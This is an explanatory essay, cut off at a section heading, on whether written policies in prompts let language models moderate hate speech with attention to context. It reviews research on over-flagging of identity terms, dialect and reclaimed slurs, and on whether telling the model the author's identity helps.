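# Can prompting make language models sensitive to context, and does their bias towards identity cues remain?

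## How language models judge offensive posts, and when identity should matter

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform keeps, hides or removes. Hate speech, which attacks people for their race, religion, sexuality or another characteristic the platform protects, is among the hardest content to moderate. Platforms receive far more posts than people can check, so they leave many decisions to software. Increasingly, that software is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) working from rules written in ordinary prose. Researchers have begun to test whether such rules can make a model consider the context of a post, or whether it still reacts to slurs and the names of minority groups.

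### From policy text to verdict

To get a verdict on a post, an engineer gives the model a prompt containing an instruction, the policy, and the post, in that order. The instruction might be to decide whether the post breaks the rules and to answer in one word. The policy sets out definitions, prohibitions, and exceptions. The model uses the whole prompt to compute how probable each possible next word is, and the answer it produces, such as "hateful" or "acceptable", is the verdict. This process does not change the model itself. The engineer can give more guidance by adding sample posts with their correct verdicts, or by asking the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

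*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the older method. Policy staff wrote guidelines, annotators used them to label a large set of posts, and engineers used the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories. When the policy changed, somebody had to relabel the old posts, which was often impractical. With a prompt, somebody only has to edit a paragraph. But a large labelled dataset averages out individual annotators' misreadings, while a prompt must convey the whole policy by itself. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which small changes of format, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, altered a model's answers considerably.

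A verdict can be wrong in either direction. Over-flagging is marking acceptable text as hateful (a false positive), and missed hate is passing hateful text as acceptable (a false negative). An overall error rate hides who bears the errors, so Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measured over-flagging group by group. They took only texts that ought to pass and computed a ratio:

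over-flagging ratio for group *i* = P(flagged | acceptable, about group *i*) ÷ P(flagged | acceptable)

If a service flags 5% of all acceptable texts and 10% of those about disabled people, the ratio for disabled people is 2. Across five moderation services, the ratio was generally above 1 for seven of the nine groups, including men and white people. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. By design, the ratio doesn't count missed hate, so a service that let most abuse through could still score well.

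Judging a post requires context as well as rules. Context is whatever beyond the words themselves determines what a post does, such as who is speaking, to whom, in reply to what, and whether the author is quoting or asserting. Under the guidance in Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, a listed slur may be allowed on Facebook and Instagram when users apply it to themselves, mean something else by it, discuss it, report on it, condemn it, or use it in an explicitly positive way. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) also counts time and intention as context, and concludes that a policy in a prompt cannot replace deliberation and appeals.

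An identity cue is anything in the input that signals a social group, such as a group name, a slur, a dialect, a profile or a stated author identity. The group may be the one the post is about (the target identity) or the one its writer belongs to (the author identity). Problems arise because context and identity cues overlap. The writer's identity is part of the context, and a model can learn it only through an identity cue.

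### What earlier classifiers learned

The first filters compared posts with a list of banned words, and users got round them by changing a letter. Trained classifiers seemed more promising because they could learn patterns from labelled examples, but some of the patterns they learned were wrong.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, trained a network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had marked as toxic or not. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the network had learned to associate the word with toxicity. To measure this bias, the team inserted different group names into sentence templates, half of them harmless and half hostile, and compared error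 rates across the names. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the names that were over-represented in toxic comments. On the template sentences, the chance that a toxic sentence scored higher than a harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%, while on ordinary comments it stayed at about 96%.

Dialect can have the same effect even when a post names no group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not confined to them. A classifier they trained on a widely used collection of tweets marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The dialect labels are approximate because they come from a program that guesses dialect from word choice. Tweets counted as inoffensive if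 the original annotators saw no offence in them, and those annotators were more likely to find offence in tweets in this dialect. If they wrongly labelled some of these tweets offensive, the true rate of over-flagging is higher than 46.3%.

In an experiment, Sap and colleagues then found that information about a tweet's author changed how people judged the same words. Crowdworkers who saw only the text judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The share was 33.1% among workers who also learned the likely dialect, and 30.1% among those who were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

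Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, was the most widely used tool of that generation. It gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and its users choose the threshold above which a post counts as toxic. When Sap and colleagues tested it, "I saw him yesterday" scored 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of African American English understand as an inoffensive equivalent, scored 0.95. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. They object that it scores text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation.

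Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the end of Perspective at 31 December 2026, offers no help with migration, and lists falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason. Some users are moving to prompted models. In the forum thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, where people who run discussion boards discuss a Perspective plug-in, one asks whether to switch to a general language model, as boards already do for spam, and another says yes. Companies also train language models, called guard models, specifically to flag harmful text. Hartmann and colleagues count it as progress that guard models such as Llama Guard accept a definition of harm in the prompt, though this lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition.

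An audit of AutoMod, the machine-learning filter for live chat on the streaming platform Twitch, shows how heavily a deployed filter can rely on slurs. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent AutoMod more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets through private streams. At its strictest setting, it blocked 22% of the hateful comments. When the team took 110 offensive messages without slurs that AutoMod had missed and replaced the group names with slurs for the same groups, it blocked all 110.

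AutoMod was just as bad at letting harmless messages through. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering sense or as endearments when the intent is clear. Shukla and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write harmless educational or empowering sentences using 20 sensitive expressions. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of them at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The sentences are artificial and the expressions were not slurs, so the result applies to reclaimed slurs only by analogy. When the researchers put Twitch's guidelines in the prompt, seven open language models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages in a comparison where AutoMod caught 24%.

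### Three pairs of posts

A model can detect more hateful posts without getting better at weighing context. Testing whether it weighs context requires knowing when a change of identity should change its judgment, which depends on both the post and the policy.

If somebody comments "Love you, my n-word" under a friend's photograph, a policy that bans slurs without exception prohibits the comment whether the author is Black (an in-group author) or white (an out-group author). A policy that permits reclaimed use, the use of a slur by members of the group it names to express pride, belonging or closeness, allows the comment only if the author is Black. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy has a similar exception for slurs that people use "self-referentially or in an empowering way". This exception is slightly looser than the definition above because it depends on whether the speaker's intention is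 clear, not on group membership. Membership is strong evidence about the intention, but a Black author can also use the n-word to wound another Black person.

Platforms do remove such posts by mistake. *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, covers five examples from five countries. Meta removed all five posts and restored them after the Board raised the cases. In one, a Turkish speaker filming in Berlin called themselves by a Turkish equivalent of the f-slur and joked about shocking other Turks in the city. In another, a video told the story of a nineteenth-century Dalit revolutionary whose name includes a caste slur that Dalits have since reclaimed. The Board treats the cases as signs of a continuing problem. Five selected appeals cannot show how common the mistake is, and researchers have built datasets of reclaimed slurs to find out.

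Now suppose two people post the same harmless sentence, "The bus was late again, so I missed the start of the film." One profile describes a Black woman and the other a white man. Under any sensible policy both verdicts should be "acceptable", and a model that gives different verdicts has failed. The gap that Sap and colleagues found between inoffensive tweets in two dialects is the same kind of failure, with dialect as the cue instead of a profile.

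The last pair is hostile. It uses a template from Dixon and colleagues that calls the people of some group "gross and universally terrible", filled in first with "Muslim" and then with "Christian". Meta's policy protects religious affiliation in general, so both sentences break it, and a model that flags only one has misapplied it. The test suite HateCheck later used such swaps systematically. The comparison works only if the policy treats the sentence the same way for both groups. Meta forbids insults about mental illness in general but allows them when they are based on gender or sexual orientation, so replacing "Muslim" with "gay" in such an insult changes the correct verdict. A model that follows this rule is applying the policy as written, even if one thinks the rule is bad.

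With the hostile sentence chosen that way, identity should change the verdict only in the slur pair, and only if the policy permits reclaimed use. Some sensitivity to identity is therefore wanted and some is not, and a prompt can fail by leaving the unwanted kind in place or by removing the wanted kind. An instruction to disregard the author's background may stop a model from treating the two bus posts differently, but also make it treat the two slur posts alike. An instruction to consider the author's background may help the model distinguish the slur posts, but also lead it to treat the bus posts differently.

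A count of changed verdicts does not show which has happened. Suppose a test contains 100 slur pairs and 100 bus pairs, under a policy that permits reclaimed use. Model A changes its verdict in 50 of each. Model B changes it in all the slur pairs, in the right direction, and in none of the bus pairs. Both models changed 100 verdicts out of 200, yet Model B made no mistakes and Model A was wrong in at least half the pairs. Residual bias therefore has to mean only those differences in verdicts between groups that the policy does not justify and that remain after a prompt meant to remove them.

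### The case for ignoring the author

Some people would reject even the wanted kind of sensitivity to identity, because they think a rule should apply to what someone wrote, regardless of who wrote it.

The simplest reason is equal treatment. If a platform keeps a Black user's comment and removes a white user's identical one, race has decided the outcome. An American court considered a workplace version of this argument. A Fox station in Philadelphia had taken Burlington, a white news anchor, off the air after he used the n-word. According to the law firm Littler, the court concluded that one could infer that race had influenced the station's decision, because it had tolerated the word from Black employees. UPI (2011) adds that the judge found no settled federal law on such a double standard and left the matter to a jury. The jury sided with the employer, according to Courthouse News.

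Offensive words may hurt the listener whatever the speaker's background. Troutman's *Federal Jury Rejects Supervisor’s “Same Race” Defense* describes a supervisor who testified that he had meant the n-word as a sign of love towards an employee. The jury did not accept this and awarded the employee $280,000 in all. HR Dive reports that a court sided with Verizon, which had dismissed a Black employee for muttering an anti-Black slur after a conversation with a colleague. Both disputes arose at work, where a listener cannot easily leave and a supervisor has power over staff, so they are weaker evidence about banter between friends on a social network.

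The US trademark office once wrote this principle into its manual. Under the manual's rule, which the Federalist Society quotes, an applicant's membership of a group, or good intentions, did not make a name acceptable if a substantial part of the group would find it objectionable. *Matal v. Tam* (2017) arose when the office refused to register The Slants, the name of an Asian-American band that wanted to reclaim the slur. The Supreme Court struck down the clause behind the refusal because the government may not deny a trademark for giving offence. The ruling does not settle whether a private platform should consider who is speaking.

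There are practical reasons too. Anyone can write anything in a profile, and many authors state no identity. Hartmann and colleagues want successors to Perspective to accept information about who is speaking and to report when it is missing. They concede this would mean holding more personal data about the people "least able to absorb the risk".

A strict identity-blind rule, however, would hurt people like the five whose posts Meta restored. It would have kept those posts down unless it allowed everyone to use the same slurs. Keeping the author's identity out of the input also does not make the verdicts neutral. Perspective never received the author's identity, yet a phrase from African American English raised its score from 6% to 95%. Similarly, Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) reported in *Facebook is overhauling its hate speech algorithms* that years of "race-blind" practice, which chiefly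 concerned target groups, had made the company more vigilant about slurs against white users while it deleted innocuous posts by people of colour. A platform can reasonably choose to ban slurs for everybody, but ignoring the author's identity has a poor record of removing bias from a classifier.

Those who want to keep the exception for reclaimed use disagree about what to change. Some would write a policy with definitions and exceptions clear enough for a model to apply. Others think a model cannot apply the exception without knowing who wrote the post, so they would include the author's identity in the prompt. A third group thinks the bias comes from training and that no wording can fix it, so they would change the model itself.

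## The view that a well-written policy is enough

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier is not trained on the policy itself. It has to infer the rule from whatever the flagged posts have in common. This is how the network that Dixon and colleagues trained learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. A prompt can state the rule directly, including any exceptions for quotation, condemnation or reclaimed use.

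People who favour this approach tend to treat a wrong decision as a sign that the policy left something out. If a model removes a joke between friends, they add an exception to the policy, which applies from the next post. OpenAI recommends the approach especially when harms change quickly, the subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, or labelled examples are scarce. Reclaimed slurs meet at least the last two conditions.

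### Turning a rulebook into a prompt

Platforms write rules at several levels, from broad principles to detailed instructions for annotators. Palla and colleagues at Spotify built their prompt from each category's name and a description of what it covers. Nobody can directly check whether a model interprets such a description as its writer intended, so the usual method is to compare the model's decisions with those of human experts, revise the description and compare again. The approach therefore still needs human labels, but for testing instead of training.

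The team tested this on 2,115 playlist requests labelled by moderators at a music platform. They rewrote the same policy in several styles and gave each version to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model was most accurate with a version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy one. It was right about 79% of the time with both a concise version and one with altered punctuation, but its verdicts on some requests differed between the two. A platform could therefore shift errors from one group of users to another just by rewording its policy, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

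Adding facts and examples to the policy raised accuracy on average, though some categories gained more than others. The wordy version did badly, so the improvement seems to come from the extra content rather than the extra length.

Palla and colleagues list five difficulties with the approach. The two technical ones are translating a policy into a prompt and the sensitivity to format that their experiment shows. Two are organisational: policy staff and engineers have to learn parts of each other's jobs, and when a verdict is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the wording or the model's interpretation of it caused the error. The fifth is that policy writers may come to prefer rules a model handles easily over rules that require judgement. For example, a platform whose model keeps misapplying the exception for reclaimed slurs could respond by deleting the exception. Palla and colleagues recommend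 testing every policy in several formats, keeping a library of hard cases such as satire, and logging each change to the prompt with the reason for it.

### Do errors come from missing instructions?

The argument for policy text is that models make mistakes because prompts leave the task underspecified. On this view, a policy text specifies the task and models do what the prompt specifies, so a good enough policy will remove the mistakes, including the biased ones.

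*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) illustrates underspecification with a travel assistant. Its developer has specified the task and the tone but not whether to remind users about visas, so some users may be turned away at a border. Moderation prompts often lack a definition of hate speech, and the model then has to decide for itself what counts. In *Which definition of hate speech*, Xiong (2026) examined how two open models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, decide this by default. Both classified hateful content accurately and identified the target group well. But they misread one criterion, dominance, and labelled almost all hostile speech as dominating, so a platform that supplies no definition gets this error by default.

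*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small changes in a prompt alter a model's answers because the prompt underspecifies the task. The study used five small models, each in a raw version and a version trained to follow instructions, on three text classification tasks and four multiple-choice tests. It compared minimal prompts, which gave no instruction, with fuller prompts that stated the task and the possible labels. On the multiple-choice tests, accuracy varied by 2 to 3 points across ten fuller prompts and by 20 to 30 points across ten minimal ones. With minimal prompts, the models also gave the label words tiny probabilities, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹ in one Llama model, so the choice between labels was close to random. Adding two solved examples for each label gave the most consistent improvement.

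This supports the argument only in part. On a news classification task, the fuller prompts did worse than the minimal ones, and none of the tasks involved hate speech. More importantly, the fuller prompts named the labels without defining them, so a prompt that asks whether a post is "hateful" or "acceptable" would already count as well specified. A policy text describes each label, and Pecher and colleagues left it to future work to test whether such descriptions help further.

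### Can a policy text specify the task?

A policy writer first has to decide what counts as hate speech. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions from research, platforms, official documents and two chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements. All the definitions describe some harmful content and a target, but only some mention consequences or implicit hate. Adding an element settles a question that the shorter definitions leave to the model, so supporters of policy text can fairly say that many prompts are vaguer than they need to be.

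But even a well-written policy leaves some questions open. A policy can state that users may apply a slur to themselves, but the model still has to determine whether a particular user is doing so. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* adds that moderators also have to interpret the broader values of a community, and a prompt can only record how someone interpreted them when it was written.

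### Do models follow the policy they are given?

In 2023, a well-written policy was generally not enough. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023) reports that almost all models of the time followed simple rules inadequately. Even the strongest version of GPT-4 failed 93 test cases, 18 of them from the basic set.

A much harder test from June 2026 gives a better idea of how well recent models perform. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) paired 1,000 chatbot conversations with written policies and asked each model to list every rule that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the policy had about 16 separate rules, and in 35.3% when it had about 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions. When the policy used invented concepts, so that the model could not rely on what it had learned about safety in training, the figure was 12.9%.

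These scores understate how well the models apply a single rule. A model that judged slightly more than 96% of rules correctly, with independent errors, would get about 54% of the 16-rule lists and 34% of the 29-rule lists exactly right. So most of the drop between the first two levels could come from the longer list alone. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, which three language models settled by majority vote. Human experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the key more than 90% of the time.

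The kinds of mistakes are more worrying for moderation. Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched keywords in the conversation without checking the scope of the rule, the speaker's stance or who had made the statement. GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot endorsed a claim it had denied or attributed to somebody else. A common mistake was to apply an exception because a single phrase resembled its condition, although the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out. An exception for reclaimed slurs could fail in the same way, by excusing a hostile user whose post contains a friendly phrase.

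### A definition of antisemitism in the prompt

Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets. The policy they gave the models was the definition of antisemitism published by the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), which the US State Department and many universities have adopted. Annotators using the same definition had marked 1,953 of the tweets as antisemitic. The definition is controversial, mainly because one of its examples of antisemitism is claiming that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour.

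The team compared several prompts. The simplest asked whether a tweet was antisemitic, without defining the word. Others added the IHRA definition, then its list of examples, then the instruction "Let's think step by step", a standard form of chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its reasoning before the verdict). The last prompt, which they call Guided-CoT, tells the model what to think about. It has five steps:

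1. Break the post down to see how the author writes.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation and news reporting.
3. Decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the IHRA definition and examples.
5. Judge the author's stance towards Jewish people.

They scored the models by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that is high only if a model catches most antisemitic posts and most of the posts it flags are antisemitic. Adding the bare definition left most models' scores the same or slightly lower. Adding the examples helped most models but hurt two, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B (8B means 8 billion parameters). When the team took a majority vote over 30 answers per tweet, Guided-CoT beat the plain step-by-step instruction by between 0.03 and 0.13. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.66.

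On an earlier version of the dataset, the same model scored 0.73, slightly above the 0.70 that other researchers had reported for a version of GPT-3.5 trained specifically to detect antisemitism. This result is important to supporters of policy text because the prompt needed no training data. But the score is still far below what a platform would want before automating the task, since about a third of the posts the model flagged were not antisemitic and it missed about a fifth of the antisemitic posts.

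Some models gave no verdict on some posts. Llama 3.1 8B often refused because it misread the task as writing antisemitic posts instead of classifying them, and Guided-CoT cut its refusals to 0.07%. Gemma 3 12B gave no usable verdict on about 15% of posts across the five prompts, mostly because it gave answers like "ambiguous". That may be a reasonable answer when context is missing. The annotators could look at images, links and replies, while the models had only the text. The models' explanations for some of the cases they missed included requests for more context.

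Patel and colleagues also removed the steps of Guided-CoT one at a time. Performance fell when they removed the search for sarcasm and quotation, the question about raising awareness, or the judgement of the author's stance. Removing the reminder to follow the IHRA definition may have improved most models' performance. The advice on how to read a post therefore seems to have helped more than the definition of antisemitism. A supporter can reply that such advice belongs in a good policy. That seems right to me, but the team designed the steps using the same dataset on which it tested them, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

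Even with Guided-CoT, all eight models made the same mistake on 260 posts. The largest group, 28%, involved offensive language, tone or stereotypes, and included most of the wrongly flagged posts. Another 25% were quotations or news reports, and included most of the missed antisemitism. A further 8% involved typing errors or unrelated topics. For example, models flagged tweets in which a typo had turned "likes" into a slur for Jews, and one by a baseball fan who regretted missing an event for the player Kiké Hernández. These cases are rare, perhaps 20 in 8,555 tweets, but it is hard to blame the policy for them, because no reading of the IHRA definition covers a baseball promotion.

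### Changing the definition

If vague definitions caused most errors, better ones should help most models. Melis and colleagues tested this by building definitions from separate elements and giving them to three small models. On HateCheck, a set of short artificial sentences that test particular abilities, Mistral 7B scored 78.6 out of 100 with no definition and 81.7 with one that listed protected characteristics, possible harms and forms of implicit hate. Flan-T5 rose from 72.2 to 76.3 with a shorter definition. Llama 3 8B scored 84.8 with no definition and at most 80.1 with any of the team's definitions. The team suspects that HateCheck was in Llama's training data, which would make its score without a definition misleadingly high.

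Specific additions to the definition affected specific kinds of error. Compared with no definition, one that exempted attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions cut Mistral's errors on misleading but harmless sentences from 34.8% to 23.3%, but raised its errors on hateful sentences with disguised spelling from 20.8% to 29.2%. The exemption may have made the model less likely to flag any sentence, rather than better at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones.

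Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, looked for errors that no definition removes. She gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B an extended version of HateCheck with 3,728 sentences, and repeated the test under seven definitions. Llama's overall accuracy barely moved, staying between 84% and 86%, but its results on particular kinds of sentences varied a lot:

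| Definition in the prompt | Correct on quotations that condemn hate | Correct on reclaimed slurs | Over-flagging | Missed hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3% | 38% | 43% | 3% |
| Intent-based | 5% | 46% | 41% | 4% |
| Restrictive | 22% | 52% | 36% | 7% |
| Modelled on Meta's policy | 16% | 52% | 39% | 3% |
| Modelled on Reddit's policy | 34% | 65% | 32% | 6% |
| Modelled on Croatian law | 11% | 40% | 47% | 2% |
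| Theoretical | 6% | 46% | 42% | 4% |

The right definition took Llama from 38% to 65% on reclaimed slurs, which supports the view that a well-written policy is enough. The results on quotations, such as "Statements like 'women are scum' are deeply hurtful," are harder to reconcile with that view. The restrictive definition explicitly states that criticism of hateful content is not hate speech, but with it Llama still flagged 78% of such sentences and Qwen flagged 53%.

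Llama got 355 sentences wrong under all seven definitions, and more than half of them quoted or mentioned hateful language to reject it. Qwen got 228 wrong, and 59% of those were of the same kind. Dragomir concludes that these errors come from the models and that rewording the prompt is unlikely to fix them. She used the same correct answers for every definition, so some answers marked wrong under the narrow Croatian definition may be faithful readings of it. But this can't explain the errors on sentences that reject hateful language, because condemning an insult is not hate speech under any of the seven definitions.

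Both studies used small models from 2024 or earlier. Larger models probably do better, but the mistakes that Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-5.5 include the same confusion between mentioning a claim and endorsing it.

### Models trained to apply any policy

Another reply is that ordinary language models were never trained to judge texts against a written policy. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models trained to do this, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They take a policy and a text, and return a verdict with their reasoning. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. To teach the tool to reason from whatever policy it receives, OpenAI rewarded it during training when its verdicts matched those of human experts.

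The extra training improved results in a test from OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), which gave a model several policies at once and counted a text as a success only if the model was right on all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the same model without the extra training, 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5, and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. But OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

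The models tested by Zhang and colleagues handled exceptions particularly poorly. The larger safeguard model listed the broken rules exactly in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, but in 2.0% when some of them were exceptions or conditions. That 2.0% rose to 42.3% when the team asked about one rule at a time and supplied the related rules alongside it. A platform could do the same, but it would have to run the model many times per post.

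The computing power these checks need is already a problem. Safety checks of this kind have used up to 16% of the computing power in some of OpenAI's launches, and the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which texts the slower model should examine. A social network would probably need a similar arrangement. The slower model could then clear a harmless post that the classifier had flagged because of a slur, but it couldn't catch hateful posts the classifier had missed, because it would never receive them.

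Newer models take the same approach. The prompt for *AdaGuard* (2026) tells the model to check a text against each numbered policy independently. Its developers first trained it on examples and then rewarded it for good answers, and the second stage produced most of the improvement. They report results by category of harm, with the largest gains in malware and disinformation, but these results can't show whether the model treats target groups differently within a category.

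OpenAI has tested gpt-oss-safeguard for identity bias in question answering, but not in moderation. It used BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. The accompanying text often gives too little information to answer them, and a biased model fills the gap with a stereotype. The larger safeguard model answered 93% of these ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 87% for the model it was built from. Despite this improvement, a model that avoids stereotypes when answering questions can still flag harmless posts about some groups more often than others. Testing for this would require giving the model a fixed policy and matched posts about different groups, then comparing how often it flags harmless posts and misses hateful ones for each group.

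## The view that the model must know who is speaking

Many posts don't make clear whether someone who uses a slur belongs to the group it names. This is a fact about the author, so a clearer policy can't supply it. People who hold this view want to put it in the prompt, for instance by stating before the post whether the author belongs to the group.

### Two kinds of reclamation

The author's identity matters more for some slurs than for others. Robin Jeshion's *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020) distinguishes two common kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of a group use the slur while openly expressing pride in belonging, and present it to everybody as a suitable name for the group. Her main example is "queer". In insular reclamation, members use the slur among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, and do not offer it to outsiders. Her main example is the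 n-word. Jusińska's *Slur Reclamation* (2021) explains that pride reclamation tends to make the word permissible for outsiders over time, while insular reclamation generally keeps it forbidden to them.

If this is right, a platform needs the author's identity mainly for slurs like the n-word. It could judge most uses of "queer" from the text alone, and so handle less personal information.

Jusińska also discusses a rival account by Claudia Bianchi, on which people who reclaim a slur echo the bigot's use of it to reject it, often ironically. This works only if listeners can tell that the speaker rejects the insult. Group membership is strong evidence that the speaker does. An outsider may reject the insult just as sincerely, but anyone who overhears could mistake the remark for a real slur. On Bianchi's account, identity is evidence of the speaker's attitude, and other evidence can sometimes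 replace it. Meta's exception, which depends on whether the speaker's intention is clear, fits this account well. A rule that reserves the n-word for Black authors fits insular reclamation better, and a model cannot apply that rule without knowing whether the author is Black.

### The same text with two different authors

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) measured how much a post's author matters. They began with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people whose profiles listed non-binary pronouns. From these they picked tweets that used slurs in apparently harmless ways but that Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, had scored as highly toxic. They made 109 templates by replacing the slur in each tweet with a blank, then filled the blanks with eight different slurs for LGBTQ+ people. The resulting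 dataset, QueerReclaimLex, keeps the wording of real tweets apart from the substituted slurs.

Two of six gender-queer annotators (people whose gender falls outside social norms, including transgender and non-binary people) then judged each text. They judged it twice, once assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur names and once assuming that the author did not. The annotators considered 15.5% of the texts harmful when they assumed an in-group author and 82.4% when they assumed an out-group author.

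These two figures limit how accurate a model can be if it sees only the text. Such a model gives a text the same verdict whoever wrote it, so when the right verdict depends on whether the author is in-group or out-group, it must be wrong for one of them. The right verdict depends on the author for at least 82.4 − 15.5 = 66.9% of the texts. If half the authors were in-group and half out-group, such a model would therefore be wrong at least a third of the time. The minimum error rate would be lower on a real platform, because outsiders seldom write posts like these.

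Part of the gap comes from the definition of harm the annotators had to use. Nine of its eleven criteria, including pejorative use of a slur, count only against an out-group author. An in-group author's post is harmful only if it makes somebody reasonably fear injury or defends an oppressive system. A policy that held in-group members responsible for insulting each other would produce a smaller gap.

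Even under this definition, whether a post counted as harmful depended on how the author used the slur as well as on the author's identity. In-group posts were more likely to count as harmful when the author applied the slur to someone else, and out-group posts were less likely to when the author recalled an incident, quoted someone, discussed the slur or objected to its use. A prompt that gives the author's identity still needs a policy that covers these uses.

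### Telling models who wrote the post

Dorn and colleagues gave the texts to three language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 (13B) and Mistral 7B, and to two older classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify. The language models received three prompts:

- The plain prompt contained the annotators' definition of harm, an explanation of in-group and out-group, and the post.
- The identity prompt added a sentence such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post."
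- The third prompt also included four solved examples, each with the author's identity, a post, a harm score and a written explanation. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting.

All three differ from a persona prompt, which tells the model to judge as if it were a certain kind of person.

With the plain prompt, the models flagged far too many in-group posts. GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful ones, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Flagging every post would have done almost as well, since about 15.5% of the posts were harmful. The best F1 on in-group posts was 0.36, from Mistral, while GPT-3.5 reached 0.72 on out-group posts. Dorn and colleagues suggest that the models treated every author as an outsider.

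Telling the models the author's identity helped less than this view implies. The best F1 on in-group posts rose only to 0.39, and LLaMA 2 hardly changed. Identifying the author as out-group helped more. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 caught many more of the harmful posts, and their F1 rose to about 0.8, although Mistral's fell.

The third prompt, which added solved examples and written explanations, made a larger difference. F1 on in-group posts rose to 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.53 for LLaMA 2. The share of LLaMA 2's flags that were correct rose from 19% with the plain prompt to 40%, while the share of harmful posts it caught fell from 90% to 78%. Given the proportion of harmful posts, these figures imply that LLaMA 2 went from wrongly flagging roughly three-quarters of the harmless in-group posts to less than a quarter. Mistral did slightly worse than with the plain prompt. It isn't clear whether the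 examples or the explanations caused the improvements, because the prompt introduced both at once.

Some posts make the author's identity clear without help from the prompt. In one template, the writer jokes that not all members of the group can code and that "some of us are actually really dumb", where "us" places the writer in the group. Both annotators saw signs of an in-group author in 464 texts, and the models scored lowest on these. The highest F1 any model reached on them with any prompt was 0.24. Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models cannot use such signs.

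That conclusion is only partly justified. F1 measures success on harmful posts, and this group had very few. The reported shares of harmful posts caught are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that only 15 of the 464 were harmful. With so few harmful posts, even a small number of false alarms lowers F1 noticeably. Mistral scored 0.24 with the solved examples, and its figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless posts, compared with more than a quarter under the plain prompt. This was partly because it flagged fewer posts of both kinds, and it missed 10 of the 15 harmful ones. LLaMA 2 improved in a more useful way. It wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless posts, down from somewhat under half, and caught 11 of the harmful posts instead of 13. So the plain prompt did produce serious over-flagging even where the author's identity was obvious, but a better prompt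 removed much of it.

The models also relied less on the particular slur as the prompt gave them more context. Dorn and colleagues tried to predict each model's harm scores only from which of the eight slurs a text contained. With the plain prompt, the slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements. The models' percentages fell with the identity prompt and again with the solved examples.

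All three language models date from 2023, and platforms can now choose much better ones. Supporters of identity prompts also need to show that the sentence about the author doesn't change verdicts on harmless posts, such as ones about late buses, where identity should make no difference. The experiment can't test this because every text contains a slur.

### Profiles instead of known identities

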